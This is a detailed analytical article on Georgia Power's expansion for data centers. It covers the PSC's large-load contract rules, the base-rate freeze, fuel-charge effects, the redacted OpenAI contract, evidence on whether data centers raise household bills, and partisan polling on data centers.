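In a companion article, *How you subsidize Big Tech with your electricity bill*, Martin and Peskoe argue that utilities offer technology companies special rates and use their monopolies to make the public cover the discount. Georgia's largest customers sign individual contracts, and the older contracts are the weakest. Trokey and colleagues found that Georgia Power had signed most of its large-load contracts in 2023 and 2024, before the PSC's new rules took effect. Those contracts run for shorter terms and lack the minimum bills, security deposits and termination payments found in the new ones, so a data center could leave without a penalty. Even under the new contracts, if a customer left early and its payments did not cover the cost of the plants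 built for it, Georgia Power could ask the PSC to let it charge other customers for the rest, although the PSC could refuse.

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge any of this. Just before the December vote, Whitfield asked the PSC to put the revenue projections behind the $8.50 on the record, arguing that nobody could enforce the promise otherwise. Two commissioners replied that the projections should be examined in the 2028 rate case. GPB News reported that the PSC denied the request, but the order shows that the commission refused to add the projections to the record but agreed to hold a hearing on whether Whitfield's clients could see them under a confidentiality agreement. The dispute over secrecy returned in 2026 with the redacted OpenAI contract.

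Georgia Power treats the projections as trade secrets. Its witnesses testified that the minimum bills in the new contracts give other customers a "higher level of protection."

### The price of gas

The base-rate freeze does not cover fuel costs, so they can reach households sooner than the cost of a plant. Gas plants expose customers to gas prices over the next 45 years.

Data centers could raise the fuel charge even if gas prices stay flat. They use electricity at a nearly constant rate day and night, and Newsome and colleagues warned that serving them may force Georgia Power to run its less efficient gas turbines for more hours. That would raise the average cost of fuel for everyone. New gas plants also need pipelines. The staff found that Georgia Power had signed a preliminary agreement for enough pipeline capacity to supply four gas units at Plant Bowen, although it was proposing only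 two there. Customers would have to pay the fixed cost of that capacity no matter how much gas the plant burned.

Durand says that households and small businesses began paying for data centers' fuel on June 1, 2026, after the PSC approved costs connected with the new units at Bowen and Wansley. Those units are not due to run until November 2029, so the charge would have to cover preparations, such as pipeline capacity, rather than gas burned in them.

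On fuel, Georgia Power told the staff it was optimistic that more large customers would join programs to use less electricity when demand is high. That could reduce the need for the least efficient turbines, but the company had not included any such savings in electricity in its request.

### No independent advocate

Georgia created the Consumers' Utility Counsel in the 1970s to represent consumers in utility cases, but stopped funding it in 2008. Robert Baker, a former PSC commissioner, has been trying to bring it back since 2011, according to Inside Climate News' *Georgia Hasn’t Had a Consumer Advocate for Electric Ratepayers for 18 Years*. Most states have such an office. Chuck Hufstetler, a Republican state senator, put the number at 46 in The Current (2025), while Durand counts Georgia as one of five states without one.

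Hufstetler's bill to restore the counsel had 16 Democratic and eight Republican sponsors. LegiScan's *Bill Text* shows that it cleared a Senate committee in February 2026 and then died. Durand says Matt Brass, the Republican chairman of the Senate Rules Committee, blocked it.

The PSC's Public Interest Advocacy Staff already represents households, and its testimony in November 2025 was as critical as anything a consumer advocate might have filed. But the staff settled a month later, and after that no public office argued against the full expansion. An independent counsel could have kept contesting the case and appealed the decision. The private groups that continued could cross-examine Georgia Power's witnesses, but Durand says that they have no right to demand documents from the company and that no other state has this restriction.

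Chris Womack, chief executive of Georgia Power's parent, Southern Company, told investors after the 2026 election that rate freezes and the benefits of growth for existing customers gave the company "a strong platform to stand on" with the new commissioners.

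## The case that data centers hold household bills down

Georgia Power tells its critics that data centers pay more than they cost and that other customers benefit. "Data centers are paying more so families and small businesses can pay less," Kim Greene, the company's chief executive, said in August 2026, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* (2026). Southern Company, the PSC's Republicans and Governor Kemp have defended the industry on similar grounds. Their best evidence is a series of PSC orders and agreements that put some of the risk of the boom on data centers and Georgia Power.

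### Fixed costs and new customers

Much of what a utility spends does not depend on how much power it sells. Georgia Power's customers owe the same for the Vogtle reactors in a busy year as in a slow one. A new customer that pays more than it costs to serve therefore leaves less for everyone else to pay:

*what other customers pay = existing costs + new costs − what data centers pay*

Data centers use so much electricity that even a small margin over the new costs brings in substantial revenue. A 3,200 MW campus running at 80 percent of its maximum all year would use about 22 million megawatt-hours. Each cent per kilowatt-hour it paid above cost would bring in about $224 million a year, equal to 3 percent of what Georgia Power collected through base rates in 2024. Data centers also run through the night, when other customers leave much of the system idle.

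In *Georgia PSC approves plan to deliver savings for electric customers* (2025), Georgia Power called its growing list of large customers "a key factor" in the base-rate freeze because they help spread fixed costs over more people and businesses.

### The rule for customers above 100 megawatts

In December 2024, Georgia Power itself asked the PSC for stricter terms. It said large projects would eventually put downward pressure on rates but needed heavy investment first, and it wanted protection in case a project never went ahead or left before paying for the plants and lines built to serve it (Georgia Power, 2024).

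The commissioners, then all Republicans, approved the request unanimously on January 23, 2025. The Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order Approving Revisions to Georgia Power Company's Rules and Regulations* (2025) covers new customers that expect to need at least 100 MW at one site. It lets Georgia Power require minimum bills, longer contracts and financial security. Georgia Power wrote in its letter that large customers "will be required" to pay any costs still outstanding when they leave, but under the rule they "may be required" to. The commission limited that discretion by ordering Georgia Power to use it in a way designed to keep existing customers from bearing any of the cost of adding large ones.

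A second order approved the framework for the contracts in April 2025. Under the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order on Georgia Power Company's Revision to Rules and Regulations* (2025), a large customer pays the regular rate or a minimum bill each month, whichever is higher. Georgia Power sets the minimum to recover the cost of the generation and transmission it is adding for that customer. A data center with a minimum bill of $10 million a month would pay that much even if it used only $7 million worth of power. If it left five years into a 15-year contract, it would owe $1.2 billion for the remaining ten years. Collateral is meant to cover some of that debt if the customer can't pay.

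The Georgia Public Service Commission (2025) announced that contracts can now run for 15 years instead of five. Georgia Power still uses upfront payments and construction contributions from customers to pay for equipment at or near the site. If the commission raises the regular rate during a contract, the data center has to pay the increase, but its minimum bill stays as agreed.

The PSC's staff thought the framework was reasonable in concept, but they reserved the right to object to individual contracts because they had not received a minimum-bill calculation they could replicate. Georgia Power has to submit each contract at least 30 days before signing it. The contract counts as approved unless the staff object in that time and the commissioners then act within another 30 days. A data center contract can therefore take effect without any elected commissioner voting on it.

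These terms address much of the concern that data centers will reserve power and then not use it, but they protect customers less once a contract ends. After a 15-year contract, customers would still owe about two-thirds of the original cost of a gas plant with a 45-year life. NRDC (2026), an environmental group, raised this problem in a letter to the staff, quoting testimony that future customers could bear the remaining depreciation if nobody renewed or replaced the contracts. Georgia Power says it can find other customers.

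### The freeze and the 2026 bill reduction

Georgia Power was due to file a rate case by July 1, 2025. On that day, the commissioners instead approved the three-year freeze on base rates, which runs through 2028.

Households may have avoided a large increase in their bills. The Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order Granting Joint Petition of Georgia Power Company* (2025) cites a company forecast that existing rates would fall $2.6 billion short of its needs over three years. Georgia Power could have asked customers for that sum, and staff witnesses saw "a very real risk" that a full rate case would raise bills. Tax credits and other accounting changes covered $853 million of the gap. The company had to cover the other $1.7 billion, except for some costs it may defer. Sales to data centers may help, but the order gives no figure for their contribution.

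The freeze has exceptions besides fuel and storm costs. Franchise fees can change each year, and Georgia Power can ask for higher base rates early if it expects its return on shareholders' equity to fall below 9.5 percent. Some of the relief only postpones costs. The order spreads what customers still owe for several coal units over 13 years, and it lets the company defer up to $300 million in depreciation on newer plants and equipment if its return would otherwise drop below 10.5 percent.

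Bills then fell in June 2026. The commissioners, who by then included two Democrats, unanimously approved a settlement that cut $4.03 a month from the bill of a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours, according to the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Bigger Savings for Ratepayers* (2026). Georgia Power had first proposed a cut of $1.32. Georgia Power's *Georgia PSC approves plan to lower overall rates* (2026) put the total savings for all customers at about $285 million a year.

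The reduction is poor evidence that data centers lower bills, because it came from two cases about fuel and storm damage. Fuel had become cheaper since the price spike that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the savings more than covered a new charge for Hurricane Helene. The staff had negotiated that charge down from about $270 million a year to $109 million, partly by spreading the cost over 67 months. Federal nuclear tax credits also helped, but Krugman reported that they would be available for only about two years.

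The same settlement provided for a review of what large customers pay for fuel, as The Current GA's *Commission approves Georgia Power fuel rate decrease* (2026) explained. The PSC is to hold a hearing and finish the review by December 2026. Whitfield, the Southern Environmental Law Center attorney, had found that Georgia Power proposed to let new data centers avoid some shared costs, including the cost of hedging against gas price changes. A company spokesperson told Krugman that large users "are paying their fair share."

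### What "downward pressure" promises

In return for the December 2025 plant approvals, Georgia Power made a promise about the years after the freeze. It increased that promise in August 2026 as part of the agreement to serve OpenAI.

| | December 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Downward pressure on a bill for 1,000 kilowatt-hours | at least $8.50 a month | at least $15 a month |
| Amount per year | $102 | $180 |
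| Years covered | 2029, 2030 and 2031 | 2029, 2030 and 2031 |
| Annual revenue from large customers behind the promise | $556 million | about $950 million |
| Condition | none; it applies even if demand falls short | enough approved contracts to cover the capacity certified in December 2025 |

The revenue figures come from the Washington Examiner's *Georgia Power puts new agreement on the table for data center loads* (2025) and FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia Power approves OpenAI contract in Effingham County*. Georgia Power has presumably already subtracted some of the cost of serving data centers from these figures. Both are far below the $3.4 billion a year that the staff expected the newly certified resources to cost by 2031.

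The $15 replaces the $8.50. Fortune put the typical household's bill at more than $175 a month in December 2025, so $15 would be a little over 8 percent of it.

Georgia Power has to carry out the promise through its next rate case, which it must file by July 1, 2028. The Georgia Public Service Commission ordered the company to treat its December forecast of data center revenue as a minimum when it calculates rates for 2029 through 2031. Counting more revenue from data centers reduces what the company can charge everyone else. If data centers pay less than the forecast, Georgia Power has to absorb the difference in those years. This is the strongest part of the company's case because it shifts some of the risk of an AI slump from households to shareholders.

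But downward pressure means only that base rates will be lower than they would otherwise have been. If Georgia Power's other costs would have added $25 a month to a household's bill in 2029, a $10 increase would still meet the $15 promise. Households can't check the promise against their own bills, because the bills don't show what they would otherwise have paid.

The larger promise has a condition that has received less attention. In a joint statement with Georgia Power, the staff of the Georgia Public Service Commission (2026) wrote that the increase to $15 applies "to the extent" that the PSC approves enough large-load contracts to cover the capacity certified in December 2025. The wording doesn't make clear whether a partial shortfall would reduce the extra $6.50 or cancel it. Georgia Power had plenty of demand by then, but the condition requires approved contracts, not just commitments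 from customers.

Georgia Power has been less careful in its advertising, telling visitors to its website that rates in Georgia are going "ONLY DOWN" and that large users will "fund a discount" of about $180 a year from 2029. The agreement with the PSC's staff supports neither statement. GPB News had made a similarly unsupported claim in December 2025, telling its audience that their power bills might be cut by $100 a year.

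### The OpenAI contract

OpenAI announced its campus in Effingham County, near Savannah, on July 22, 2026. The company expects to spend $20 billion on it and to receive 3,200 MW in phases from 2028 to 2032, which would make it the state's largest electricity user. According to Axios' *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia* (2026), OpenAI said that guarantees were in place to keep residential prices from rising and that it would cut its own use when demand is high, before others were affected.

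FOX 5 Atlanta reported that OpenAI would pay for all the infrastructure needed to serve the site and let Georgia Power reduce deliveries by up to 1,000 MW at peak times. Those reductions could also save other customers money. A utility builds enough plants to meet peak demand, so it needs fewer new ones to serve a customer that can give up nearly a third of its power at the peak.

Hubbard told The Current GA that the PSC had received a 100-page unsigned contract on July 15 (*State regulator reviews OpenAI Georgia Power contract*, 2026). He and Alicia Johnson, the other Democrat, thought the deal was risky for residential customers (Kann, *Georgia Power deal to serve $20B OpenAI data center*, 2026). The staff were also preparing to object. Georgia Power then got more time, with July 27 counted as the official filing date. On August 26, about an hour before the new deadline, the company and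 the staff signed the agreement containing the $15 promise.

Georgia Power also agreed not to seek payment from customers below 100 MW for any costs that a data center leaves unpaid by ending its contract early. The agreement also requires the company to tell the commission within 15 days after a large customer gives notice that it will end its contract early.

Shaw, the Republican chairman, said the contract had some of the strongest residential protections in the country, and Johnson said she was satisfied with its safeguards. Georgia Conservation Voters, which campaigned for the Democrats, said the deal "might represent the cutting edge of data center regulation in this country," according to The Current GA's *PSC boosts safeguards in Georgia Power's massive contract with OpenAI* (2026). The group added that this would depend on a commission majority willing to enforce it in 2028. The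 staff's threat to object had evidently won better terms during the review.

But the pledge covers only data centers whose contracts the PSC's staff reviewed under the 2025 rule, which leaves out the weaker contracts from 2023 and 2024. It lasts only for the rest of a customer's original contract term. Georgia Power will measure any shortfall against the costs it forecast, so the pledge may not cover overruns at a new plant. Liz Coyle of Georgia Watch, a consumer group, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the letter was "full of 'ifs'" that could still let costs shift to other customers.

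The public can't read the contract behind these promises. Georgia Power submitted all of it as a trade secret in its *Executed Large Load Contract Filing* (2026), saying that the terms were sensitive, contained competitive information and were covered by a nondisclosure agreement. The company had also fully redacted the six earlier contracts filed under the rule. It generally argues that disclosure would put it at an economic disadvantage.

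That argument is somewhat persuasive on price. Georgia competes with other states for data centers, and a developer who knew what OpenAI was paying would probably ask for the same price or a lower one. It's harder to see why all 100 pages of the contract need the same protection, especially when Georgia Power cites its safeguards to reassure the public.

Patrick King II complained in NRDC's *Transparency, Accountability Needed in Open AI Contract with Georgia Power* that the contract was "redacted in its entirety." He argued that customers deserved to know how a contract that might require billions of dollars in investment would affect them. After the PSC approved it, Winckler called the process "tumultuous and secretive" in the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's statement *Georgia PSC Approves Secret OpenAI Contract*. The critics mainly object that nobody outside the PSC and the companies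 can tell whether the minimum bill covers the cost of serving OpenAI, or whether the contract lasts long enough to pay for the plants.

The PSC's staff have seen the contract and its supporting documents, and they concluded that Georgia Power's large-load contracts protect other customers from bearing any of the cost. Their judgment carries some weight because they had challenged the company in 2025 and again that August. Georgia Power also agreed to publish a summary of each new contract, a report on its data center customers twice a year, and the minimum revenue forecast behind the $15. The forecast will let critics check the revenue side of the calculation, but they would still need to know what costs Georgia Power is subtracting.

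### Kemp's argument about jobs and poorer counties

Kemp's defense of data centers rests on jobs as well as power bills. In June 2026 he called Bottoms's proposal for a statewide pause "insane" and said that poor parts of Georgia were begging for data centers because they wanted jobs (Hallas, 2026, *Kemp warns Lance Bottoms's anti-data center plan is dangerous for Georgia*). On this view, a pause would let opposition in some communities take an opportunity away from others.

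In July, Kemp joined President Trump at the White House to promote a deal meant to shield consumers from the electricity costs of nearby data centers. By August he was also presenting the industry as part of a contest with China. "This is a race we cannot afford to lose," he told business leaders in Gwinnett County, as Bluestein (2026) reported in *How Brian Kemp became the champion of Georgia's data center future*. He defended the state's tax breaks for data centers and said misinformation had given them a bad name. "We're not trying to force them where people don't want them," he added.

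The Georgia Chamber of Commerce was meanwhile looking for local leaders who wanted data centers. If many poor counties came forward, that would support Kemp's claim about demand for data centers, though it wouldn't show how many permanent jobs they bring. The investment totals that supporters cite don't show this either, because much of a data center's cost is computers and electrical equipment, and it needs far more workers during construction than afterward. OpenAI's promise of $80 million in benefits is more specific, but that is only 0.4 percent of what the company plans to spend on the campus.

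Kemp's claim about jobs and the critics' claim about bills could both be true. The county that hosts a data center gets most of the jobs and the property tax, while any effect on base rates reaches Georgia Power customers across the state.

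## Have data centers raised Georgia bills so far, and will they?

Georgia Power's household bills rose steeply between 2023 and 2025 because of fuel costs, the Vogtle reactors and the rising cost of running the utility. The public record attributes none of the increase to data centers, though they may already be adding to the fuel charge, perhaps by as much as $3 a month. Their main effect on bills, whether up or down, is still to come, because the rate freeze keeps the cost of the new plants out of base rates through 2028.

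### Six increases and their causes

By 2025, a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month was paying $43 more than in 2022, according to company data in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Feel like your Georgia Power bill is high this summer?* (2025). News outlets reported the size of three of the six increases when the PSC approved them. Subtracting those three from $43 leaves about $17 for the other three.

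| Took effect | Added to a monthly bill | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | about $4 | Base rates |
| June 2023 | about $16 | Fuel |
| Summer 2023 | part of the remaining $17 | First new Vogtle reactor |
| January 2024 | part of the remaining $17 | Base rates |
| May 2024 | part of the remaining $17 | Second new Vogtle reactor |
| January 2025 | $5.48 or $5.84 | Base rates |

The sum is approximate because some reports used an average customer and others a household using exactly 1,000 kilowatt-hours. The two figures for January 2025 come from Georgia Recorder's *Georgia Power bills set to rise again Jan. 1*, which gave $5.48, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, which gave $5.84. Someone may have transposed the digits. The higher figure fits better with the 3.5 percent increase on a $165 bill that the Journal-Constitution reported.

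Fuel was the largest single item. Gas prices jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine, and Georgia Power spent far more on fuel than its customers were paying for it. By mid-2023 customers owed the company more than $2 billion, as Newsome and colleagues recounted in testimony from April 2026. The June 2023 increase, about 12 percent according to WNEG Radio's *GA Power’s Rate increase starts on June 1* (2023), began paying off that debt. The company's attempts to protect customers from gas prices made matters slightly worse. Its hedging program, which buys financial contracts meant to soften price spikes, lost $273 million from 2023 through 2025, and customers covered the losses through the fuel charge. (The program had saved them $247 million in 2022.)

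Two of the increases paid for Vogtle, according to The Blackshear Times' *Georgia Power hiking rates next month*. Together they can't have added more than about $17 a month, and probably added less, because that sum also has to cover the January 2024 base-rate increase. Durand, the consumer advocate, gives a much higher figure: 25 percent for the May 2024 increase alone, out of a total of 40 percent over three years. A 25 percent rise in the whole bill would have been more than $30, which doesn't fit with the other increases, so the percentage may refer to base rates only. The $43 total is about a third of the 2022 bill, which is also less than Durand's 40 percent. Households had already paid Vogtle's financing charges for years, so the two increases understate what it has cost them.

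The three January increases came from a base-rate plan that the PSC approved in late 2022. Georgia Power said it needed the money for grid improvements, cleaner energy and customer service. In 2025 its chief financial officer, Aaron Abramovitz, attributed the company's overall rise in costs to higher interest rates, inflation, and investment in new power plants and transmission lines, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Power’s plan to freeze rates is not as sweet* (2025). Some of that investment may have been for data centers, since the company was by then preparing for them, but Abramovitz's explanation doesn't include a figure for that share.

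None of the six increases was for storm damage. Customers began paying the cost of Hurricane Helene in June 2026, when the overall bill went down.

The timing also suggests that data centers did not cause the increases. Georgia Power first told the PSC in October 2023 about the surge in demand from large customers. Five months earlier, the PSC's staff had warned that decisions made since 2020 could add $55 to $60 to an average monthly bill, WNEG Radio reported. Most of the $43 increase therefore came from decisions made before the data center forecasts that led to the current expansion.

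Many customers saw their bills rise by much more than $43, and weather caused much of the difference. One family that had moved to Valdosta, in South Georgia, received a bill for $505 in the summer of 2025. July was about two degrees hotter than normal across most of the state, and Georgia Power's summer price per kilowatt-hour rises as a household uses more. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the base price on the standard plan was 8.6 cents per kilowatt-hour for the first 650, 14.3 cents for the next 350 and 14.8 cents above 1,000. Before fuel and other charges, a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours would owe about $106, and one using 2,000 would owe about $254. Air conditioning would explain most of such a high bill, though a customer who was reading about data centers could easily have connected it to them.

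Nor has Georgia Power put a figure on what data centers have saved households so far.

### The fuel charge

Large customers pay for fuel differently from households, which may already be costing households money. Most new data centers buy much of their power under real-time pricing. Each pays a price for use above an agreed baseline that changes every hour with Georgia Power's cost of producing more electricity.

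Georgia Power credits part of the revenue from those sales to its fuel account and counts the rest as base revenue, which pays for plants and lines. Customers on the regular fuel charge, including households, pay the fuel costs that this credit doesn't cover. If the company credits too little, households pay more for fuel even when the data center has paid a fair price overall.

Newsome and colleagues found that the credit was lower than Georgia Power's average fuel cost in all 36 months from 2023 through 2025, by an average of about $9 per megawatt-hour. They wrote that real-time customers "may be paying less for fuel" than everyone else, and estimated that the gap could approach $200 million a year. A household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $2.75 a month of that if it were spread over the roughly 72 million megawatt-hours a year on which customers pay the regular fuel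 charge.

The $200 million figure is closer to an upper limit than a best estimate. In a footnote, the staff multiplied two round numbers, 20 million megawatt-hours and $10 per megawatt-hour. Real-time customers include factories as well as data centers. Some of the gap may also be legitimate, because a customer that uses a lot of power at night, when efficient plants would otherwise sit idle, costs less than average to supply.

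The staff had firmer evidence about one part of the problem, pipeline fees. Georgia Power pays pipeline companies a fixed fee to reserve space for its gas and recovers it through the fuel account. None of the real-time revenue appeared to go toward that fee. The staff put the possible shortfall at $57.6 million over the three years, or about 26 cents a month for the same household. They asked the company to explain and to change its method, but did not ask the PSC to order a refund. Consumer advocates told WABE (2026) that other Georgians were paying for infrastructure needed only because of data centers.

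Georgia Power answered that customers on real-time pricing pay the cost they impose in each hour and bear the risk of expensive hours themselves. This is a reasonable defense of the price data centers pay, but it does not address the staff's complaint, which is about where the money goes afterward.

The fuel effect should grow as more data centers open. For the same testimony, the staff ran Georgia Power's planning model with and without the expected new large customers. Adding them raised the average cost of fuel by 5 to 11 percent in each month of 2028 that the model covered, because Georgia Power would have to buy more power and burn more gas and coal. Georgia Recorder (2026) described this as a possible rise of up to 11 percent in the average cost for residential customers, but the increase applies only to fuel, not the whole bill. Georgia Power had proposed a charge of about 3.7 cents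 per kilowatt-hour for current fuel, or $37 a month for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours, so an increase of 5 to 11 percent would add roughly $2 to $4 a month. Households would pay less if real-time customers covered the extra cost.

This is the best available study of how data centers affect Georgia bills, because it isolates their effect instead of comparing one year with another. But it covers only fuel, and the monthly results are hidden because Georgia Power claims they are trade secrets.

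The June 2026 bill reduction masks some of this pressure. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Georgia Power agrees to modest bill relief, lower profits* (2026) reports that new fuel and storm costs were adding about $6 a month. Bills fell only because customers finished paying off an older fuel debt that had cost them more than $10 a month. The charge for current fuel was going up. Georgia Power had proposed increases of about 6 percent in summer and 18 percent in winter, and the staff expected costs to keep rising each year, partly because higher sales would require more purchased power. Data centers account for much of that growth in sales, so the current fuel charge may include some of their cost.

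The commissioners opened the promised investigation into real-time pricing on July 7, 2026. Hubbard wanted a broader one, but the Republican majority voted the proposal down after a Georgia Power representative said it would take longer and go beyond the settlement.

Even a ruling against Georgia Power might bring households only temporary relief. The Georgia Public Service Commission explained that if it moves money from base revenue to the fuel account, the settlement lets the company record the amount as a debt and try to collect it in the next rate case. The commission's staff and other parties could then argue that only large customers should pay it. Unless the commission agrees, households could get a lower fuel charge now and pay for it through base rates from 2029.

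### Load growth and prices in other states

In *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, Wiser, O’Shaughnessy and colleagues (2025) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, tested whether growing demand raises electricity prices. They measured how much the average price in each of the 48 contiguous states changed from 2019 to 2024, after inflation, and used a regression to separate the effect of growing sales from that of seven other factors, including rooftop solar, renewable energy mandates, exposure to gas prices and major power outages.

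Electricity prices tended to fall in states where demand grew. A 10 percent increase in electricity sales was associated with a price drop of 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, plus or minus 0.1 cents. The relationship was in the same direction in all five overlapping five-year periods the researchers examined, and was statistically significant in three. The full model's estimates were within half a cent of the actual price change in 38 states.

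Wiser and colleagues think the main reason is that utilities were spending heavily on things unrelated to growth, especially replacing old wires and equipment. A utility that has to replace a line can spread the cost over more sales if demand is rising. Higher prices could also have produced this pattern by driving customers away, but they argue that electricity use responds too little to price over five years for this to matter much.

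These results favor Georgia Power's side of the argument. The large exception is residential prices, for which the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Businesses accounted for most of the growth, and the researchers say that the way regulators divide costs has tended to benefit large customers. Households in growing states didn't clearly lose, but the study gives no good reason to think they gained much. This is close to what Martin and Peskoe's argument about cost shifting implies, but it is far from proof that households subsidized anyone.

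Georgia's expansion is also much larger than anything in the data, and a straight line fitted to a period of modest growth is not much of a guide to growth on this scale. Georgia Power expects its winter peak to grow by 58 percent in seven years. If sales grew at the same rate, the Berkeley result would imply a price cut of about 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $35 on 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Georgia Power itself promises only $15 of downward pressure.

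Data centers' past effect on bills may be a poor guide to their future effect, mainly because of the price of new plants. A utility with spare capacity can serve a new customer mostly with its existing plants, but once that capacity is gone, it has to build more. Customers pay the most for a plant in its early years, and Georgia Power is adding thousands of megawatts of new plants at once, soon after its finance chief complained about inflation and interest rates.

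Other regions have already seen sudden increases. In the mid-Atlantic states, utilities pay for power plants to be available through a regional auction, and Wiser and colleagues note that recent auctions had "sizable impacts" on retail prices from 2025. The auction pays old and new plants the same price, so a shortage raises the price paid to all of them at once. Kim Greene, Georgia Power's chief executive, used the contrast to defend the company in *Data centers raise electric prices and lower reliability, but not in Georgia* (Greene, 2026), crediting the state's long-range planning and its rules for large customers.

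Greene is right about the auction. The PSC bases rates on what Georgia Power's plants cost, so growing demand doesn't automatically raise the price of power from old plants. This protects households from a sudden jump in bills, but not from the gradual cost of building new plants. Any increase will come later, through a rate case.

### An invented example

A made-up example shows how the same data centers could lower or raise a household's bill. Suppose a utility collects $10 billion a year and sells 80 billion kilowatt-hours. Its average price is 12.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours pays $125.

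Data centers then arrive. The utility builds plants and lines for them that add $2 billion a year in fixed costs, and it expects to sell them 20 billion kilowatt-hours. To keep the arithmetic simple, fuel costs are left out and all the other customers pay the same price. The utility now has to collect $12 billion. Whatever the data centers don't pay, the other customers owe:

*household bill = ($12 billion − data center payments) ÷ 80 billion × 1,000*

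| | Expected sales at 11 cents | Expected sales at 9 cents | Half the expected sales at 11 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers buy | 20 billion kWh | 20 billion kWh | 10 billion kWh |
| Data centers pay | $2.2 billion | $1.8 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Other customers owe | $9.8 billion | $10.2 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Price for other customers | 12.25 cents | 12.75 cents | 13.625 cents |
| Household bill | $122.50 | $127.50 | $136.25 |

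Households break even if the data centers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is the plants' $2 billion cost divided by 20 billion kilowatt-hours. At 11 cents, households save money even though the data centers pay less than the old average of 12.5 cents. At 9 cents, households lose $2.50 a month. If the data centers pay 11 cents but buy only half as much power as the utility expected, households lose $11.25 a month, because the plants cost the same either way.

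Minimum bills are meant to prevent that last outcome. If the contracts require the data centers to pay at least $2 billion a year however little power they use, the other customers owe $10 billion and the household's bill returns to $125. With a minimum of $1.5 billion, the bill would be $131.25. Georgia's large-load rule is meant to produce the first result, but the older contracts without minimum bills leave customers exposed to something like the $136.25 case.

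A minimum bill protects households only if it is high enough and lasts long enough. If the plants ran over budget and cost $2.3 billion a year, but the minimum stayed at $2 billion, the household would pay $128.75 with sales at half the expected level. If the contracts ended after 15 years, the data centers left, and customers still owed $1.4 billion a year on the plants, the bill would be $142.50 unless the utility found another buyer for the power. The Georgia Public Service Commission said in December 2025 that Georgia Power's financial guarantee prevented "the possibility of stranded assets," meaning plants that customers have to pay for but nobody needs. That claim is too strong because the guarantee lasts only three years.

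Georgia's break-even price is not public, but a rough guess is possible from the staff's estimate that the resources certified in December 2025 will cost $3.4 billion a year. Georgia Power forecasts sales of 165.7 million megawatt-hours in 2031, up from roughly 92 million now, a figure that includes the staff's rounded number for real-time sales. If the new resources served all the growth, they would cost about 4.6 cents per additional kilowatt-hour. If only half the growth came and Georgia Power still built everything, they would cost about 9.2 cents.

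The true figures are higher because this calculation leaves out fuel, new transmission lines and any other plants needed to meet the growth. For comparison, households on the standard plan paid a base price of 8.1 cents from October to May, which also covers neighborhood power lines that a data center doesn't use. So Georgia Power's claim that data centers can cover their costs is plausible if they buy as much power as the company expects. It is much less plausible if they buy half as much, unless minimum bills make up the difference.

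### What would settle it

Publishing contract prices would help most, because outside analysts could then compare each data center's minimum bill with the cost of the plants and lines built to serve it.

A published cost study would show how Georgia Power divides shared costs among its customers. The Georgia Public Service Commission (PSC) ordered such studies in April 2024 to ensure that data centers pay their total costs, according to its fact sheet. Another study is due with the 2028 rate case, according to NRDC's *Georgia PSC Vote Keeps Public in the Dark About Energy Rates*.

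Critics and the company could still disagree about how to divide the cost of power plants. In a hypothetical case, households use 50 megawatts on average but 100 at the busiest hour, while a data center draws a steady 50. If the PSC divides the cost by total energy used, each group pays half. If it divides the cost by use at the busiest hour, households pay two-thirds. Both methods have good arguments behind them. Utilities build plants to meet the peak, but a customer that runs all night gets more use out of them. A study that reported only one result would leave out much of the dispute.

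Demand will be easier to check, by comparing how much electricity data centers buy over the next few years with what Georgia Power expected when it asked for the plants. Swartz (2026) reports in *Georgia PSC changes loom as Southern posts strong earnings* that data centers and manufacturers drove Southern Company's profits in the third quarter of 2026, a sign that some of the expected customers have arrived and are paying. But most of the contracted demand is still to come.

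The 2028 rate case will be the PSC's first chance to divide the cost of the new plants among customers. The resulting change in base rates might not show whether data centers raised household bills. Rates could rise in 2029 because of costs that the freeze postponed, even if data centers were paying more than their share, or stay flat because other costs fell. To isolate the effect of data centers, the commissioners could have Georgia Power calculate household rates twice, once with the data centers and the plants built for them and once without either, much as the staff did for fuel.

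## How far Republicans and Democrats shared the hostility

Opposition to data centers spread through Georgia well before the cost of serving them could reach base rates. In polls, large majorities of Democrats opposed more data centers, but Republicans were about evenly divided. Some descriptions of the opposition suggest broader agreement than the polls do. Bethea (2026), in *Above the Waterline*, a column for Rough Draft Atlanta, described a "bipartisan backlash," and Brionté McCorkle of Georgia Conservation Voters said she had never seen an issue so clearly unite people.

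### Opinion by party

The best evidence is a telephone poll of 1,000 likely Georgia voters that the University of Georgia conducted for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution on October 7–15, 2026. Sixty-one percent opposed building more data centers in the state to serve AI (Donastorg 2026, *AJC poll*). Among Democrats, 79 percent were somewhat or strongly opposed, compared with 47 percent of Republicans. Nearly seven in ten voters said the U.S. government should do more to regulate AI instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves, including 82 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans.

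Donastorg paraphrases the questions, so it is unclear whether interviewers mentioned AI when they asked about data centers. If they did, some of the opposition may have come from people who distrusted AI more than the data centers themselves.

The October poll's margin of error was 3.1 percentage points for the whole sample and wider for each party. In a July poll of likely Georgia voters by AARP (2026), an advocacy group for older Americans, 36 percent called themselves Republicans. If Republicans made up the same share of the October poll, their margin would be about 5 points, so the true figure for the party could be slightly more than half rather than 47 percent.

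The poll counted people as likely voters only if they had voted in the 2022 or 2024 general election or the 2026 primary (Sabetai and Minshew 2026, *Interactive*), so it missed people voting for the first time. It also showed a tie for governor three weeks before Bottoms won by almost nine points. Late deciders may explain the difference, or the sample may have had too few Democrats. If the sample had too few Democrats, the 61 percent would be a little low, but the figures for each party would change less.

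The UGA Survey Research Center says it takes no work from parties, candidates or campaigns. It lists Georgia Power and the Georgia Chamber of Commerce as past clients, but also Georgia Watch, the consumer group that criticized the OpenAI agreement.

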